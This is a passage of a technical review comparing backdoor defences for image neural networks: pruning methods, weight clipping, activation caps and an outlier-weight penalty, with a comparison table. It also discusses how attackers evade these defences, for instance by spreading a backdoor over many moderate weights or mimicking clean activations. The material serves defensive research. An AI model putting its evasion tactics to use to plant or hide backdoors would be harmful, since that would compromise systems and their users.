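In federated learning, malicious clients can restore a backdoor during fine-tuning, and zeroing extreme weights afterwards doesn't always undo this. In Wu and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST experiments, one backdoor succeeded 17.1% of the time after fine-tuning and zeroing, but 4.6% of the time when they skipped fine-tuning.

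The effect is smaller with clean data. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a network on clean data after RNP had removed a BadNets backdoor, attack success rose from 0.20% to 3.78% and clean accuracy from 92.22% to 92.64%. RNP had removed whole filters, so if those filters stayed out of the network, the rise in attack success must have come through the remaining ones.

Removing a neuron can be more permanent than clipping a weight. Further training cannot restore a channel that the defender has deleted from the network's architecture. If she only sets the channel's weights to zero, training may make them nonzero again, depending on the channel's bias and on whether she keeps the pruning mask in place.

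### The one direct test

Zhao and colleagues compared the penalty with an $L_2$ penalty and weight clipping in fast adversarial training. They clipped each weight according to its ratio to the layer's mean, using "the same threshold" as the penalty, presumably a ratio of 10. They averaged each method's results over three runs.

With the $L_2$ penalty, the network lost its resistance to adversarial attacks late in training. Clipping partly prevented catastrophic overfitting, but training was unstable, and the overfitting could return at any point. Clipping also made the network slightly less robust. With the outlier penalty, training stayed stable.

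This is good evidence that the penalty suits fast adversarial training better than clipping at that one limit. It's weaker evidence about clipping in general, because the penalty pushes hard at ratios where clipping does nothing. Clipping at a ratio of 4 or 5 would have matched the penalty more closely, and it might have been more stable or might have damaged the network.

The test doesn't show how the methods rank against ordinary backdoors, because it measures resistance to adversarial attacks and none of the networks contained an attacker's trigger. Fast adversarial training also computes new alterations for the current network at every step, so if clipping closes one shortcut, the next alterations can exploit another. A BadNets trigger stays the same, and a user who clips a finished network doesn't train it on triggered pictures afterwards. Clipping might therefore work better against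 BadNets than it did in this test.

The penalty might also work worse against an ordinary backdoor, which may not produce outlier weights for it to suppress. Catastrophic overfitting produced such weights, but strong alterations to unlearnable examples produced few or none.

The $L_2$ penalty's ranking is just as uncertain. It failed in fast adversarial training but gave some protection against backdoors in the federated experiments and in fine-tuning by Zhu, Wei and colleagues. Neither of the backdoor studies included the outlier penalty, so their results can't show which penalty protects better.

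Zhao and colleagues also compare their results with LAP, which perturbs both the weights and the images during training to make the network robust to changes in its weights. They argue that making all the weights robust limits how well a network can fit clean images, whereas their penalty restricts only the abnormal ones. LAP's published results are 63.73% accuracy on clean images and 19.55% under AutoAttack. With FGSM-MEP, the penalty's best checkpoint did better on both, at 65.26% on clean images and 22.47% under AutoAttack. With FGSM-RS, it did better on clean images, at 74.33%, but worse under AutoAttack, at 15.72%. The LAP figures come from a different paper, so small differences may be due to the experimental set-up.

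### The methods side by side

The table lists the main ways to remove neurons, limit values and penalise weights. The last three columns matter most when choosing a method, because each method can only find backdoors that have the characteristic it relies on.

| Method | Stage | Acts on | Data needed | Reported cost | Assumed sign of a backdoor | Known failure | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
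| Fine-Pruning | After training | Neurons in the last convolutional layer, then all weights | Clean images | 1,427 s | Neurons that are quiet on clean images | Blend, with only 500 clean images | Backdoors in image and speech networks |
| ANP | After training | Neurons in all layers | About 500 clean images | 241.5 s | Neurons sensitive to small changes | Feature collision; few poisoned images | Image backdoors |
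| RNP | After training | Filters in all layers | About 500 clean images | 123 s | Filters with low masks after unlearning and recovery | EfficientNet-B0; few poisoned images | Image backdoors |
| CLP | After training | Channels | None | 2.87 s | Channels that could respond very strongly | Feature collision, LIRA and DFST | Image backdoors |
| Zeroing extreme weights | After training | Single weights in the last convolutional layer | A small validation set | No time given | Extreme weights | Wider networks, unless pruned first | Backdoors in federated image networks |
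| Activation caps (MMAC) | After training | Channel outputs | 50 clean images, apparently per class | 274 s | Unusually large activations | Chessboard trigger | Image backdoors |
| Weight clipping | During training | Single weights | The training set | No time given | Extreme weights | Unstable training | Catastrophic overfitting |
| Outlier penalty | During training | Single convolutional weights | The training set | About 6 s added to 15.4 minutes | Extreme weights | Strong alterations that need no outliers | Catastrophic overfitting and unlearnable examples |

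The pruning methods have more known failures partly because researchers have tested them on more attacks. The penalty having fewer known failures doesn't mean that it's more reliable.

Pruning sometimes fails severely. Li and colleagues tested ANP against BadNets with fewer poisoned images than the usual 5,000. With 500, ANP left attack success at 75.8% and reduced clean accuracy to 59.42%. With 250, it removed the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy to 14.42%. A penalty might also work poorly here, since so few poisoned images may not produce weights that stand out, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this case.

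An attacker can also try to hide the sign that a defence relies on. Li and colleagues trained a backdoored network to copy the activations of a clean one, which should make backdoor neurons harder to distinguish. The attack then succeeded 24.81% of the time after ANP and 13.22% after RNP. An attacker who expects a limit on weights could spread the backdoor over many ordinary ones. Training with the penalty favours this, because 20 moderate weights can add far less to the penalty than one extreme weight, so the penalty may change the form of a backdoor without preventing it.

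### Why the times can't be ranked

The times in the table come from different papers, and the same method can take very different times from one paper to another. ANP took 241.5 seconds in Wu and Wang's experiments, 505 seconds in tests by Lin and colleagues, and at most 26 seconds in tests by Zheng and colleagues, though all three groups used CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer ResNet. Fine-Pruning took 1,427.1 seconds in Wu and Wang's experiments and at most 26 seconds in Zheng and colleagues' tests. These differences are larger than most of the differences between methods in the table.

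Hardware is one likely reason the reported times differ, but Wu and Wang don't say what they used. Lin and colleagues also included the time for loading and testing. Running ANP for 100 iterations instead of 2,000 should take roughly a twentieth of the time, so a faster time in another paper might only mean that training stopped after fewer iterations.

The penalty's 6 seconds are extra time within a training run of more than 15 minutes. Zhao and colleagues round to a tenth of a minute, so the true difference could be anything from nearly 0 to 12 seconds. A defender who has only a finished network would instead need the full 15.5 minutes to train a new one.

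None of these figures includes the search for good settings. Once ANP or CLP has scored the neurons, the defender can try another threshold almost immediately, but she has to train the network again to try another value of $\eta$.

### Combining the approaches

Hard edits and a penalty are mathematically compatible, so a defender could use both, and each could make up for a weakness of the other.

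One option is to clip first and then fine-tune with the penalty, because adding the penalty to a finished network without clipping could damage it. At a learning rate of 0.1, which Zhao and colleagues used in fast adversarial training, a gradient of 256 would move the invented outlier from 0.16 to about −25 in one step. After clipping to 0.058, the layer's mean absolute value is about 0.0105 and the gradient only about 0.02, so the first step is small. The penalty could then stop the weight from growing back.

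Using the penalty on clean data might also help distinguish useful outliers from backdoor ones. If a large weight reduces the loss on clean pictures, the gradient of that loss will counteract the penalty and keep the weight large. A backdoor weight whose input is zero on clean pictures gets no gradient from the loss, so the penalty shrinks it. This is an advantage over clipping, which treats both weights alike, and over using the penalty in the original training, where the poisoned pictures keep the backdoor weight large. However, if a trigger shares its weights with clean features, the loss on clean pictures would still partly counteract the penalty on those weights.

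A defender can also apply the penalty during training and prune afterwards. If a backdoor without extreme weights has to rely on dormant neurons, as Wu and colleagues suggest, pruning could remove a backdoor that survives the penalty. In Wu and colleagues' wider network, pruning and zeroing weights worked better together than either did alone, though they zeroed the weights after training instead of penalising them during it.

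The choice of pruning method would matter. CLP identifies channels to prune by their unusually strong weights, so the penalty could hide those channels from it. Fine-Pruning uses activity and ANP uses sensitivity, which a penalty on weights wouldn't necessarily hide. Fine-Pruning already follows pruning with fine-tuning, so a defender could add the penalty to that stage without changing the rest of the method.

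These are arguments rather than results. Zhao and colleagues tested backdoor fine-tuning methods on catastrophic overfitting, and separately tested the penalty on both catastrophic overfitting and unlearnable examples. A direct test would be to train networks on the same poisoned data with and without the penalty, then prune half the networks in each group. Comparing attack success and clean accuracy across the four resulting groups would show whether the penalty makes pruning more effective, makes no difference, or hides the backdoor from pruning.
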